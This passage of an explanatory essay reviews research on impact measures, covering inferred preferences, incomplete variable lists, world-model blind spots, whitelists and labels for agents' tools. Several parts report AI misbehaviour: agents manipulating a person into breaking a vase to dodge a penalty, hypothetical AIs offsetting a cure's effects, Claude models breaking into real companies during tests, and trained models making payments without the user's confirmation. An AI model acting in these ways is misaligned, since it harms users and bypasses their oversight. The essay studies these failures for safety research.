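| Vase on the way to the door | Go round it | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Toy train running on a track | Don't step on it | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apple trees and a basket, no instructions | Pick apples | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Train that needs a battery, which the instructions mention | Use up a battery | Only with a low weight | Only with a low weight | Succeeded |
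| Train that needs a battery, which the instructions leave out | Use up a battery | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Go round it | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the second test, the agent with the penalty for changed features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave the train's changing position no weight, because a preference about it didn't help explain what the robot saw. Excluding Krakovna's irrelevant factors requires this kind of filter. A floor covered in Alice's footprints would likewise suggest that she doesn't mind disturbing the dust.

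The battery tests show the main advantage of RLSP over a neutral measure. Using up a battery is irreversible, so relative reachability penalizes it. With RLSP, the robot saw that one of the two original batteries was gone and the train was still running, and inferred that Alice wanted it to run. It also inferred, probably wrongly, that she disliked batteries, because either preference would have led to nearly the same behavior.

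RLSP failed the last test because the vase was nowhere near any sensible route from Alice's starting point to her goal. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it also considered pasts in which the fastest route went through the vase, so it avoided the vase. The method also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too high, the robot still tends to learn what to avoid, but it infers from only two apples in 100 steps that Alice isn't interested in apples.

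Shah and colleagues give a more worrying example of what the method misses. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so a robot that infers what people want from the effects of their actions would not learn this. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor matter for household robots but think it could be a problem for more capable systems. This brings back part of the blacklist objection, because the method is most informative about things that people could easily have ruined and didn't, and least informative about things that only a new and more powerful agent could ruin.

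Krakovna has described the inferred weights as effectively an impact measure that needs no human input. The weights needed none, but people wrote the features, including the number of broken vases. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from the state of a room which of the listed variables matter, but not that it could come up with the list.

### Removing the hand-written features

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, tried to replace the list with learned features. Their version, Deep RLSP, also had to work where nobody could enumerate every possible past, so it samples pasts by simulating backwards from the current state. One neural network predicts which action led to a given state, and a second predicts the state before that action. After up to ten such steps, the system has a plausible starting point. It then simulates forwards from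 there, acting as Alice would if the current estimate of her weights were right.

The two runs give the correction to the weights:

change in θ ∝ E[Σ φ(s), backwards] − E[Σ φ(s), forwards]

Here φ(s) is the list of learned features. If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase is broken in the forward run but whole in the backward run, which has to end in the observed state. The correction then raises the reward for whole vases and lowers it for broken ones. It reaches zero when the two runs agree.

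The features come from an autoencoder that turns each state into 30 numbers. Lindner and colleagues trained it separately because a single observed state has too little information to learn both the features and their weights. A system that tried to learn both might infer that Alice wanted exactly this state and nothing else.

They tested the method on jointed bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. An expert agent first learned each task from the true reward. Deep RLSP then received only a few states from the expert's behavior and had to infer the expert's goal. The researchers compared it with a shortcut that rewards any state whose features resemble those of the observed states, without simulating the past, and with GAIL, an imitation method that was also given the expert's action and the next state. The table gives the average scores from three runs with a single observed state.

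| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Similar-features shortcut | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Half-cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged hopper, points lost for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something in every task without a written list of features, but it performed far below expert level. Its pendulum score has a standard error of 299, which one near-success and two complete failures would produce. The shortcut did better in the three running and hopping tasks, so a single state can carry a lot of information about running even if the system ignores how the state came about. The simulated past was essential for less obvious skills. Deep RLSP learned from one state to balance the half-cheetah on its front leg, though the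 cheetah sometimes fell over, and the shortcut produced nothing similar.

Lindner and colleagues also ran Deep RLSP in the grid worlds with the vases, trains and batteries, and it behaved as RLSP had. But for these tests they went back to hand-written features, because they did not expect an autoencoder to find the right ones. The doors, for example, were locations with nothing to mark them as important. The experiments therefore tested learned features on movement and hand-written features on side effects, and did not show whether a system with learned features would avoid breaking the vase.

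The shortcut's result in the vase room shows how much can depend on how people encode a feature. The feature was the number of broken vases, which was zero in the observed state, so the shortcut gave it no weight and the robot broke the vase. Lindner and colleagues think counting unbroken vases instead would probably have fixed this, although in a room with a known number of vases the two counts contain the same information. Deep RLSP avoided the vase because it compares two simulated runs, which differ in either count.

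The autoencoder learned its features from recordings of random behavior, but a pendulum falls over almost at once when an agent moves it at random. For that task the researchers had to add recordings of an expert keeping it upright, so the features contained information about the desired outcome before the inference began. They also tried replacing the simulator with a learned model of the world, and the resulting behavior worked in the model but not in the actual environment.

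The inferred rewards also became less reliable when an agent optimized them harder. In the balancing and jumping tests, the behavior Deep RLSP learned while inferring the reward looked reasonable, but an agent trained for longer on the final reward jumped erratically, fell over or did forward flips. If an impact penalty used weights like these, a more capable agent might find states that score well but nobody wants.

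The pendulum example suggests that learned features will reflect what people care about only if the training data does. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences (2020)* proposes to get such features by training agents around people. An agent that has to get along with people to reach its goal must learn something about their preferences, and it sees far more situations than anyone could label. The paper gives evidence that agents pick up these preferences when trained among simulated humans, but not when trained without them. If Alice stops the robot whenever it breaks something, the robot has a reason to track the vase even if it is rewarded only for moving a box. Designers would then have to find the variable that tracks the vase inside the agent before they could put it in a penalty.

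## How each kind of variable fails

A robot can break a vase without penalty because nobody included the vase in the list of variables to measure, or because the robot's learned model doesn't track it. Designers have a better chance of catching the first mistake, because they can read a list and ask what is missing, which they can't do with a few hundred unnamed learned variables.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that any model of a complex real setting leaves things out, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that was carefully tested to make sure it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. The car may still drive through puddles at full speed and soak people on the pavement, because its model doesn't include splashing.

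### What an incomplete list costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a robot's goal includes only some of the things people value. In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about, and higher is always better. Resources are limited, so the robot can't raise every attribute indefinitely, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designers name only J of the L attributes, and the robot raises a score based on those J as far as the resource limit allows.

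Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the designers left out is at its floor. If an unlisted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed one, so the state would not be final.

A system that recommends content illustrates the model. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers list only revenue and engagement. The table uses illustrative starting values and a floor of zero.

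| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| The system has used up the spare resources | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The system has maximized revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, but with diversity held at 6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6 | 0 | 17.3 |

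At first the system can increase revenue and engagement without harming anything. Then it starts to sacrifice diversity and well-being to raise revenue and engagement further, and for a while people still gain. After utility peaks, each further trade does more harm than good, and utility falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually falls this low whichever pair of attributes the designers list.

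An attribute at its floor isn't always a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete list of attributes eventually takes utility below any given level. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.) Suitable diminishing returns are enough to satisfy this condition. The second is that at least one unlisted attribute has a low enough floor.

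The theorems are about goals, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein put their variables in a penalty. But a penalty that keeps some attributes constant only stops the system from trading away those attributes. In the last row of the table, the designers have protected diversity, and the system takes everything it can from well-being instead.

Two of the model's assumptions make it more pessimistic than Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal. First, the robot's score keeps rising with more of a listed attribute, whereas an AI that gets no credit beyond a thousand paperclips has little reason to keep going. Second, the attributes affect one another only through the shared resource limit. In reality, unhappy users might leave, and a penalty on changes in the number of users would then give well-being some protection. People who propose listing billions of variables hope that nearly everything people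 value is linked in this way to something on the list. The theorems are most worrying for attributes without such a link.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first propose that the robot hold every unlisted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the robot's score is then a real gain for people, provided the score values the listed attributes as people do. In the example, the system would stop at the second row, with a total of 19.5. But it can't keep well-being constant unless something in its model changes when well-being does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard for a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes". If the designers could define a variable for well-being, they could have put it on the list. The remedy needs a description that goes beyond the list, which a learned representation might provide.

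The second remedy is to let people revise the robot's goal at regular intervals. In the worst case this is useless, because between two checks the robot might destroy a huge amount of something unlisted for a tiny gain elsewhere. The only safe response to such a robot is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, people can do better by always listing the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources those attributes require. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and people must notice when an unlisted attribute is falling. A soaked pedestrian will complain, but a gradual loss of community well-being could go on for years before anyone connects it with the ranking system.

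### One variable, opposite effects

Designers can choose a variable for the right subject and still get misleading scores. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives an example from medicine. Researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. According to the paper, the results conflicted because total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises either one raises the total.

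Suppose a meal-planning AI has an impact penalty on changes in a person's total cholesterol, and the person's risk is LDL minus HDL. This toy formula is enough to show the problem.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 60 | 180 | | |
| A | 140 | 60 | 200 | +20 | +20 |
| B | 120 | 80 | 200 | +20 | −20 |
| C | 140 | 40 | 180 | 0 | +40 |

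Diets A and B get the same penalty, although A harms the person and B helps. Diet C is the worst of the three but gets no penalty, because the two changes cancel out.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state the condition that total cholesterol violates. They call it the abstract invariance condition: two detailed values may share one coarse value only if they have the same effects further on. Let τ be the function that turns a detailed description v into a coarse one, let f give the values that follow from v, and let u stand for outside influences. In simplified form, the condition is:

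if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u)) for every u

A variable fails when it treats situations with different consequences as the same. For example, diets A and B have the same total but lead to different risks. A description that doesn't distinguish a vase on a table from one about to fall off a conveyor belt fails in the same way.

Whether a variable passes depends on which effects one includes. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* points out that total cholesterol might be a good variable for another disease that depends only on the total. LDL also groups a vast number of arrangements of atoms, but this does no harm if they all affect the heart in the same way. So someone has to decide that heart disease matters before anyone can call total cholesterol too coarse.

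Designers can fix the variable by splitting it, but only if they suspect that it needs splitting. In the case of cholesterol, conflicting diet studies gave researchers reason to suspect this. Redrawing the causal arrows does not help. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, under one interpretation of what an intervention is, a model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease is invalid, and so is a model with the arrow reversed. Xia and Bareinboim note that people usually assume the invariance condition, which is hard to verify because the true detailed model is rarely available.

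Their own remedy keeps the coarse variable and treats it as a mixture of the detailed values behind it. In their example, two insurance plans are both "cheap", but one leads to an approved claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. At one company, four in five of the cheap plans sold are the better one, so a cheap plan from that company has an approval probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The other company has the reverse mixture, so its probability is 0.26.

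This makes the coarse variable usable for prediction as long as the mixture stays the same, but an AI can change the mixture. If it had a reason to choose the bad plan every time, the true approval probability would be 0.1, and an impact score based on the old mixture would miss most of the harm.

Learned variables can have the same fault. An encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers discards information, and Xia and Bareinboim note that this breaks the condition whenever the lost information affects what happens later.

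### What learned variables leave out

What an encoder discards depends on its training. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an encoder to rebuild images from two video games. It reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the side walls in one game, but failed to reproduce road tiles that the driver needed in the other. The researchers suggest that training the encoder to predict rewards as well would help it focus on relevant areas, but it might then need retraining for each new task.

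Training for a task is a worse problem for an impact measure than Ha and Schmidhuber's remark suggests, because side effects are by definition changes outside the task. In an example from *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022), a robot arm must reach a red block. An older world model lost track of the red block, while the paper's model predicted its position well but ignored the blue and orange blocks. This is good for reaching the target, but a robot whose impact penalty used those predictions could knock the other blocks off the table without a penalty.

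*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* recently measured how poorly learned variables can record an obstacle's position. In its test, a planner steers a ball through a maze with one block, which is clearly visible in the camera images. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action, but moved the block so that the action caused a collision in one scene and was safe in the other. A world model turned each scene into 192 numbers, called its latent state. The typical distance between the two latent states in a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between scenes from different pairs. A safety filter using these numbers couldn't distinguish the two scenes in any of the 600 pairs. An impact penalty based on the distance between latent states would likewise be close to zero if something moved the block.

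The researchers had set the filter to let through about 2% of dangerous actions. It let through 1.8% overall but 15.3% of those where only the block caused the danger, so an overall test would not have revealed the problem.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, explain how a model can predict well and still lose important information. They study models that predict their own future codes instead of future images. Suppose one part of a system settles down by itself and another runs away unless somebody corrects it, like a pole balanced on a cart. If the encoder keeps only the first part, the model can predict its next code perfectly, provided that part evolves independently of the second. Such models usually have an extra training term that rewards well-spread codes to prevent constant output, but the settling part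 can satisfy this term too. Toso and colleagues prove that, for some linear systems, training can therefore reach its best possible score with every unstable direction missing. This loss matters because many side effects start as small changes that grow.

Their remedy is to train the model to also work out which actions the agent took, using only the codes from before and after. In a linear system, a model that does this perfectly can't discard any direction that the actions can reach within the chosen number of steps. That would suit an impact measure, which needs to track whatever the agent can change. The world model in the block experiment already had this extra training, but the ball can't push the block, so the block's position reveals nothing about what the ball did. In a real kitchen, the position of a robot's arm may be enough to reveal its actions, whether or not a vase has fallen.

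Sometimes the information never reaches the model. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter always did so when its model was trained on ordinary and infrared images, but it failed in 85% of trials when the model was trained on ordinary images alone.

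Kim and colleagues contrast models that learn their variables with older robots, whose designers specify variables such as temperature. An older robot may be unable to measure the temperature, but its model includes a variable for it, so the robot can track how uncertain it is about the temperature. They call this a "known unknown". A model that learns its variables from images that don't show temperature may have no such variable and so no uncertainty about it, which makes temperature an "unknown unknown". Tracking this uncertainty is an advantage of variables chosen by people, but it is limited to the variables they think of.

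This problem was also hard to see from ordinary accuracy. A simple classifier correctly labeled 87% of moments as safe or unsafe from the encoded camera images. But most moments were safe, and when safe and unsafe moments counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Researchers have found ways to repair particular blind spots. Kim and colleagues trained a model with the infrared camera and then ran it with only the ordinary camera, which made the robot safer but also more cautious. In the maze, a separate encoder that learned only from labels of safe and dangerous actions distinguished 86% of the pairs, and its filter blocked 16% of safe actions instead of 30%. Adding the same labels to the world model's own training let it distinguish only 10% of the pairs. The maze results come from one environment and one world model. Both repairs also needed somebody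 to decide that temperature or collisions mattered, so they fill gaps people already know about and would still miss the credit card under the fridge.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) suggests looking for unknown gaps by rebuilding images from the compressed representation, since anything missing from the copy may be something the model lost. This check would have missed the failure in the colored-blocks example, where the autoencoder's copies of the current images contained every block and the blue and orange ones disappeared only from the predicted futures. Designers would have to inspect the predictions too, because an impact penalty uses them.

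The system could also produce several different plans and let a person choose, an option Klassen and colleagues take from earlier work on planning. The person may know about a side effect that the model can't represent, but checking plans takes effort that people can't always spare.

A learned representation can also contain the right information and still give a bad score. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a world model of two connected rooms. A simple readout could recover positions from the latent state almost perfectly (correlation 0.99). But the squared distance between latent states had a correlation of only 0.43 with real distance. The latent distance stopped rising at a real distance of about 80 units and fell beyond about 120. If an impact penalty used such a distance, an agent that had already moved something a long way could lower its penalty by moving it further.

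In that experiment, replacing the distance without retraining the model raised the share of distant goals the planner reached from 26% to 98%. The repair was less reliable with another set of trained weights, where the planner reached 34% with a learned replacement and 70% with a simpler linear one. The learned replacement had been fitted to codes of real images, but the planner applied it to codes of imagined ones.

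### A penalty that stops distinguishing actions

A penalty that counts every effect, however small, stops working once an agent's model connects everything to everything. A small calculation based on Yudkowsky's description in the Arbital article on low impact shows how the agent's behavior changes.

Suppose R is the fraction of variables an action affects, and its weight is 1. A robot's direct route earns a reward of 2.0 and breaks a vase, while the careful route earns 1.9. In a model with ten variables, the direct route affects four and the careful route two:

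Direct: 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6

Careful: 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7

The robot takes the careful route. Later it learns more physics, and its model correctly shows that every movement has some minute effect on everything else. R is now 1 for both routes:

Direct: 2.0 − 1 = 1.0

Careful: 1.9 − 1 = 0.9

The robot now breaks the vase, although its goal and the penalty formula haven't changed. No penalty weight would make it prefer the careful route again. Doing nothing still scores 0, so a larger weight would only make the robot stop doing its task.

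Better tests during training might not catch this, because the penalty does work at that stage. Yudkowsky warns that the change might come only after the AI has become too intelligent for people to shut down. A better understanding of existing abilities is enough to cause this failure, whereas the blacklist objection was about new abilities.

One advantage of a fixed list of variables is that it doesn't grow with the agent's model. But if any effect counts, however small, the measure can still saturate, so that every action registers as having an impact. This happens because a good enough model will connect every action with a listed variable such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Armstrong and Levinstein reduce this problem by sorting each variable's values into coarse bins and using the probability of each bin, which a tiny change in air pressure hardly affects.

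Yudkowsky isn't satisfied with counting only foreseeable effects, and asks whether an AI could then release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. He also considers a penalty based on how far things move, with a measure of distance that would work in any model the AI might adopt. Such a measure is hard to design, partly because a penalty on moving atoms could fall to zero once the AI decides that only quarks exist. The penalty would also create new incentives. An AI that had cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged, or it might build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturbed the weather.

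Designers could instead freeze the representation that the penalty uses, much as Turner and colleagues froze their value network in SafeLife. The penalty would keep using the distinctions it had in training, but it would have no variables for anything the agent learned about afterwards.

### When the agent's predictions are wrong

Under either choice of variables, a wrong forecast gives a wrong score. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Its model could recognize a spill from camera images once it had happened. But with the camera alone, the model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that then caused one. Adding a touch sensor, which let the model detect whether the bottle was full, reduced these errors to one. If a robot has no such sensor, designers can make it more cautious to allow for its model's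 record of errors.

An agent may also misjudge its whole situation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. This suggests that an impact estimate based on such beliefs would be too low, because the agent would expect breaking into a simulated company to harm nobody, though Anthropic did not report this as a finding.

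| Failure | Which choice it affects | Would people notice? | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the variable | Chosen by people | Often only after harm occurs, and slow harm may escape attention | Hold unlisted attributes fixed, which requires a way to represent them; revise the list regularly |
| One variable hides opposite effects | Both | When results conflict, as in the diet studies | Split the variable, or treat it as a mixture |
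| The representation lacks something that matters | Learned | Not from overall accuracy; pairs of scenes that differ in one detail can reveal it | Extra sensors or safety labels in training; training the model to identify the agent's actions |
| Distance between latent states doesn't match the size of a change | Learned | Yes, if they compare it with real distances | Replace the distance measure |
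| The penalty becomes the same for every action | Mainly learned; also a fixed list if any effect counts | Probably not in training | Coarse bins and probabilities; a frozen representation, which misses new abilities |
| The agent predicts wrongly | Both | Usually after the event | Better sensors; more caution where predictions have been unreliable |

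## What it costs people to specify variables

The simplest protection against a missing variable is a longer list, but a person has to write it. At one variable per second, one person would need about 278,000 hours to list a billion variables, or 139 working years of 2,000 hours each. Listing twenty billion, the number in Armstrong and Levinstein's nickname for their proposal, would take nearly 2,800 working years.

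One second is barely enough time to read "air pressure in Dhaka", and a person specifying that variable must also choose a date and sort the possible readings into bins. At one minute per variable, specifying a billion variables would take about 8,300 working years. At $20 an hour, the wages would come to about $333 million, which a large company could afford. But the thousands of people doing the work would also have to avoid filling the list with variables that always change together.

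A language model could write the list much faster, but it would then determine what counts as a change. People could check a random sample of 3,000 entries in 50 minutes, at one second each. If they found no faults, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one entry in a thousand is faulty. That still allows up to a million faulty entries in a list of a billion. Checking entries also wouldn't uncover omissions, which were the usual error when Djaffal and colleagues had language models formalize open-ended situations.

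### Asking only about features that matter

People can instead leave most variables undecided until a plan depends on them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies factored decision problems, which describe each state by the values of separate features, such as whether a door is open. The robot may change some features, such as its own position, and must never change others, such as the condition of a priceless vase. It has no information about what the user thinks of changes to the rest, so it leaves those features alone until the user gives permission.

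The robot first works out which of the unknown features are worth asking about. In one example, it has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a clean carpet. It starts by planning as if it could change every unknown feature. This plan would dirty the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. With the carpet off limits, its next plan would move a box and open a door, so these are relevant too. It continues until it has tried every combination of the relevant features and no new ones appear. None of the plans affects the third box or the outside door, so the robot never asks about them. In the worst case the number of plans doubles with each relevant feature, but in this example the algorithm can skip 11 of the 16 combinations.

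Now suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about k features. Let c be the set of features the user would allow it to change, and let u(q, c) be the value of the robot's best safe plan after it has asked about the features in q. The maximum regret of asking about q is:

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [ u(q′, c) − u(q, c) ]

The maximum regret of a set q is the most the robot could lose by asking about q instead of another set q′ of the same size. The robot chooses the q with the smallest maximum regret.

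For example, suppose k = 2. The best route crosses the hall carpet and the study carpet and is worth 10. Crossing the hall carpet but walking round the study carpet is worth 9. A route that crosses only the kitchen rug is worth 8. A long route that avoids every carpet and rug is worth 0.

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and study carpets | The user would allow only the kitchen rug | 8 |
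| Study carpet and kitchen rug | The user would allow only the hall and study carpets | 10 |
| Hall carpet and kitchen rug | The user would allow only the hall and study carpets | 1 |

A robot that asked only about its preferred route would ask about the two carpets. Under the rule, the robot instead asks about the hall carpet and the kitchen rug, because a yes to either one is enough to allow a good route.

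Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on 1,500 random layouts of a simulated office with 36 squares and ten carpets. The robot could ask one question about k carpets before it moved. Their algorithm always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, and it was faster than checking every question. A greedy method did nearly as well when k was small, and even random questions did well when k was close to ten. The algorithm's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. Because the researchers fixed k in advance, the experiments measure how good the questions were but don't show how many carpets a robot needs to ask about. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, deals with a robot that has no safe plan at the start. The robot tries to ask about as few side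 effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

A poorly chosen question makes the robot less efficient but no less safe, since the robot still leaves every unknown feature alone. However, this guarantee covers only features in the robot's model, which Zhang and colleagues assume is complete. Klassen and colleagues also note that the method relies on the model including the relevant features. People still have to supply the variables when the robot uses feature queries, though they don't have to decide about every one.

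Real permissions are also more complicated than yes or no. A user may not mind an open door as long as the robot closes it before finishing. Zhang and colleagues can handle this by adding "may change, but must change back" as a possible answer, though each refinement gives the robot more possible questions to consider. But if all the boxes have the same status, the robot only needs to ask about one.

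### Listing permitted changes

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), published a few months before AUP, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) proposed a different way to shorten the list. People would list the changes an agent may make, and all others would be penalized. The agent divides what it sees into objects and keeps a probability for what each one is, such as 95% vase and 5% shards. If an action moves probability from "vase" to "shards", the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount moved, unless that change is on the list. People can show the agent videos of acceptable changes instead of writing the list by hand.

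The whitelist permits each change in one direction only, so permission to turn shards into a vase doesn't include permission to break one. With 1,000 kinds of object there are 999,000 possible changes from one kind to another, and people only have to show the agent the few they approve of. Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where agents had to reach a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with the whitelist completed every level without a side effect when sensor noise was reasonable.

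A forgotten entry is also less dangerous here than on a list of variables to protect, because the agent just misses an opportunity. This holds only if the agent's categories can describe the harm. Erasing a hard drive with a magnet, for example, would bring no penalty, because the drive would still look like a hard drive.

But the missed opportunities may include the best solutions. Suppose a household robot has to stop a leaking pipe, and the best fix is to cut up an old rubber glove and seal the leak with the strips. If none of the videos showed someone cutting up a glove, the robot gets a penalty for doing so and may just put a bucket under the pipe. A commenter on Turner's follow-up post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, expected this problem in any complex task where people don't know in advance which actions they want. The whitelist would then stop the agent from "coming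 up with new unforeseen solutions".

Turner considered this fairly harmless as long as the agent could ask for permission. If many promising plans depended on one forbidden change, the agent could ask about that change, as the robot in the office asks about a carpet. Turner was more worried that an intelligent agent would find harmful plans using only permitted changes, or exploit technicalities in how it recognizes objects.

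A whitelist may also have to differ from job to job. Another comment on the follow-up post points out that putting a vase on a conveyor belt endangers it in most places but is an ordinary step in a vase factory, so whoever approves the change from "vase near belt" to "vase on belt" needs to know where the belt goes. A comment on *Worrying about the Vase* says the list would also need to include the important long-term consequences of success, such as people living longer after a cure, or the agent would have a reason to offset them.

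The original version also penalized the agent for changes that people made. An agent could avoid these penalties by stopping people from acting or by locking objects away. The version in the follow-up post is meant to count only the effects the agent is responsible for, but Turner found that this lets the agent avoid the penalty by manipulating a person into breaking the vase. Approving changes one at a time does not settle which kinds of influence over people are acceptable.

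### Labels for an agent's tools

Many current AI agents are language models that act by calling tools, such as a program that sends an email or deletes a calendar entry. Designers of these agents have a much shorter list to write, because they can describe each tool instead of everything the tool might affect.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a test environment called EffectWorld on this principle. Each tool has one of four labels:

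| Label | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer without looking at or changing anything stored | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it for something already known |
| Read | Looks at stored information without changing it | Find events in a calendar | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current state first |
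| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The labels depend on a tool's consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient will have read it, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox. Each tool also has a flag for whether repeating a call makes a difference, and a list of the resources it reads and writes. For example, the tool for updating a meeting reads and writes only that meeting's entry, while the tool for finding meetings reads all the entries.

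These declarations take little work to write. The office assistant in EffectWorld has 18 tools, and each needs one label, one flag and a pattern for its resources. A program can then replay an agent's calls and find every rule the agent broke, without a person or another AI judging the result. The program also marks a task as failed if the agent changed anything outside the goal, which makes it an impact measure based on variables chosen by people.

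Kovalenko and Redchych used EffectWorld to train small language models on examples of correct behavior. The table shows the results for their main model, Qwen3-4B, when it could make several calls in one turn.

| Test | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 498 office tasks of the kinds used in training | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| 775 office tasks, including eight new kinds and some irrelevant tools | 51.7% | 81.5% |
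| 547 online shopping tasks, using 17 tools the model had never seen | 74.4% | 82.6% |

In the first test, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation before training, while an early version of the trained model made none. In the second test, violations of the safety rules fell from 0.15 to 0.004 per task. But in the shop, the number of unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24. Success at buying an item fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the version, because the trained models often paid without asking. When the user objected to the wording of the answer, the models paid again.

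The confirmation habit transferred only in part, because the model never saw the labels. It was instructed to confirm any irreversible action, but it saw only each tool's name, description and inputs. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that it attached the habit to the names of the office tools. Learning to ask before deleting an event didn't help it recognize that it should also ask before placing an order. The same thing happened with three other small models, which made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop before training and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards.

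The researchers then wrote the labels into the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the EffectWorld examples, so that the habit couldn't depend on particular names. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19. The model completed 50% of purchase tasks after asking first, up from 32% but still below the untrained model's 75%. Kovalenko and Redchych think the examples contained too few different names. Other training could also weaken the habit. When the researchers taught the model to decline requests that none of its tools could fulfill, it made 64 unconfirmed destructive calls.

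People can write the labels in an afternoon, but getting a model to act on them for unfamiliar tools is harder. Software outside the model could instead refuse any destructive call that the user hasn't confirmed. That would work for unfamiliar tools too, as long as somebody had labeled them correctly.

### What the standard labels leave out

People could feasibly label every tool. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted 98,291 tools on the servers they could reach through the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. At one minute per tool, labeling them all would take about 1,640 hours, less than one working year. The companies that publish the tools can also share the work.

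The protocol already has four optional yes-or-no labels for whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether it deals with outside systems. Trofimov and Novikov found in July 2026 that 74% of the tools had at least one label and 61.7% had all four. However, one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on each. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no label.

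Many of the labels are also uninformative. The "destructive" label was present on 65.8% of tools, but it means nothing on a tool that only reads. The label was present and applicable on only 12.9% of tools, and 3.1% were declared destructive. The researchers read the labels without running the tools, so they don't know how many of these declarations were true.

Even an accurate set of labels would be too coarse. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has 1,500 euros to book a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, but their total exceeds the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and finds that the flight is non-refundable. To avoid this, the agent would have needed to know before booking whether it could get the money back or reserve the flight temporarily. None of the four labels covers either point.

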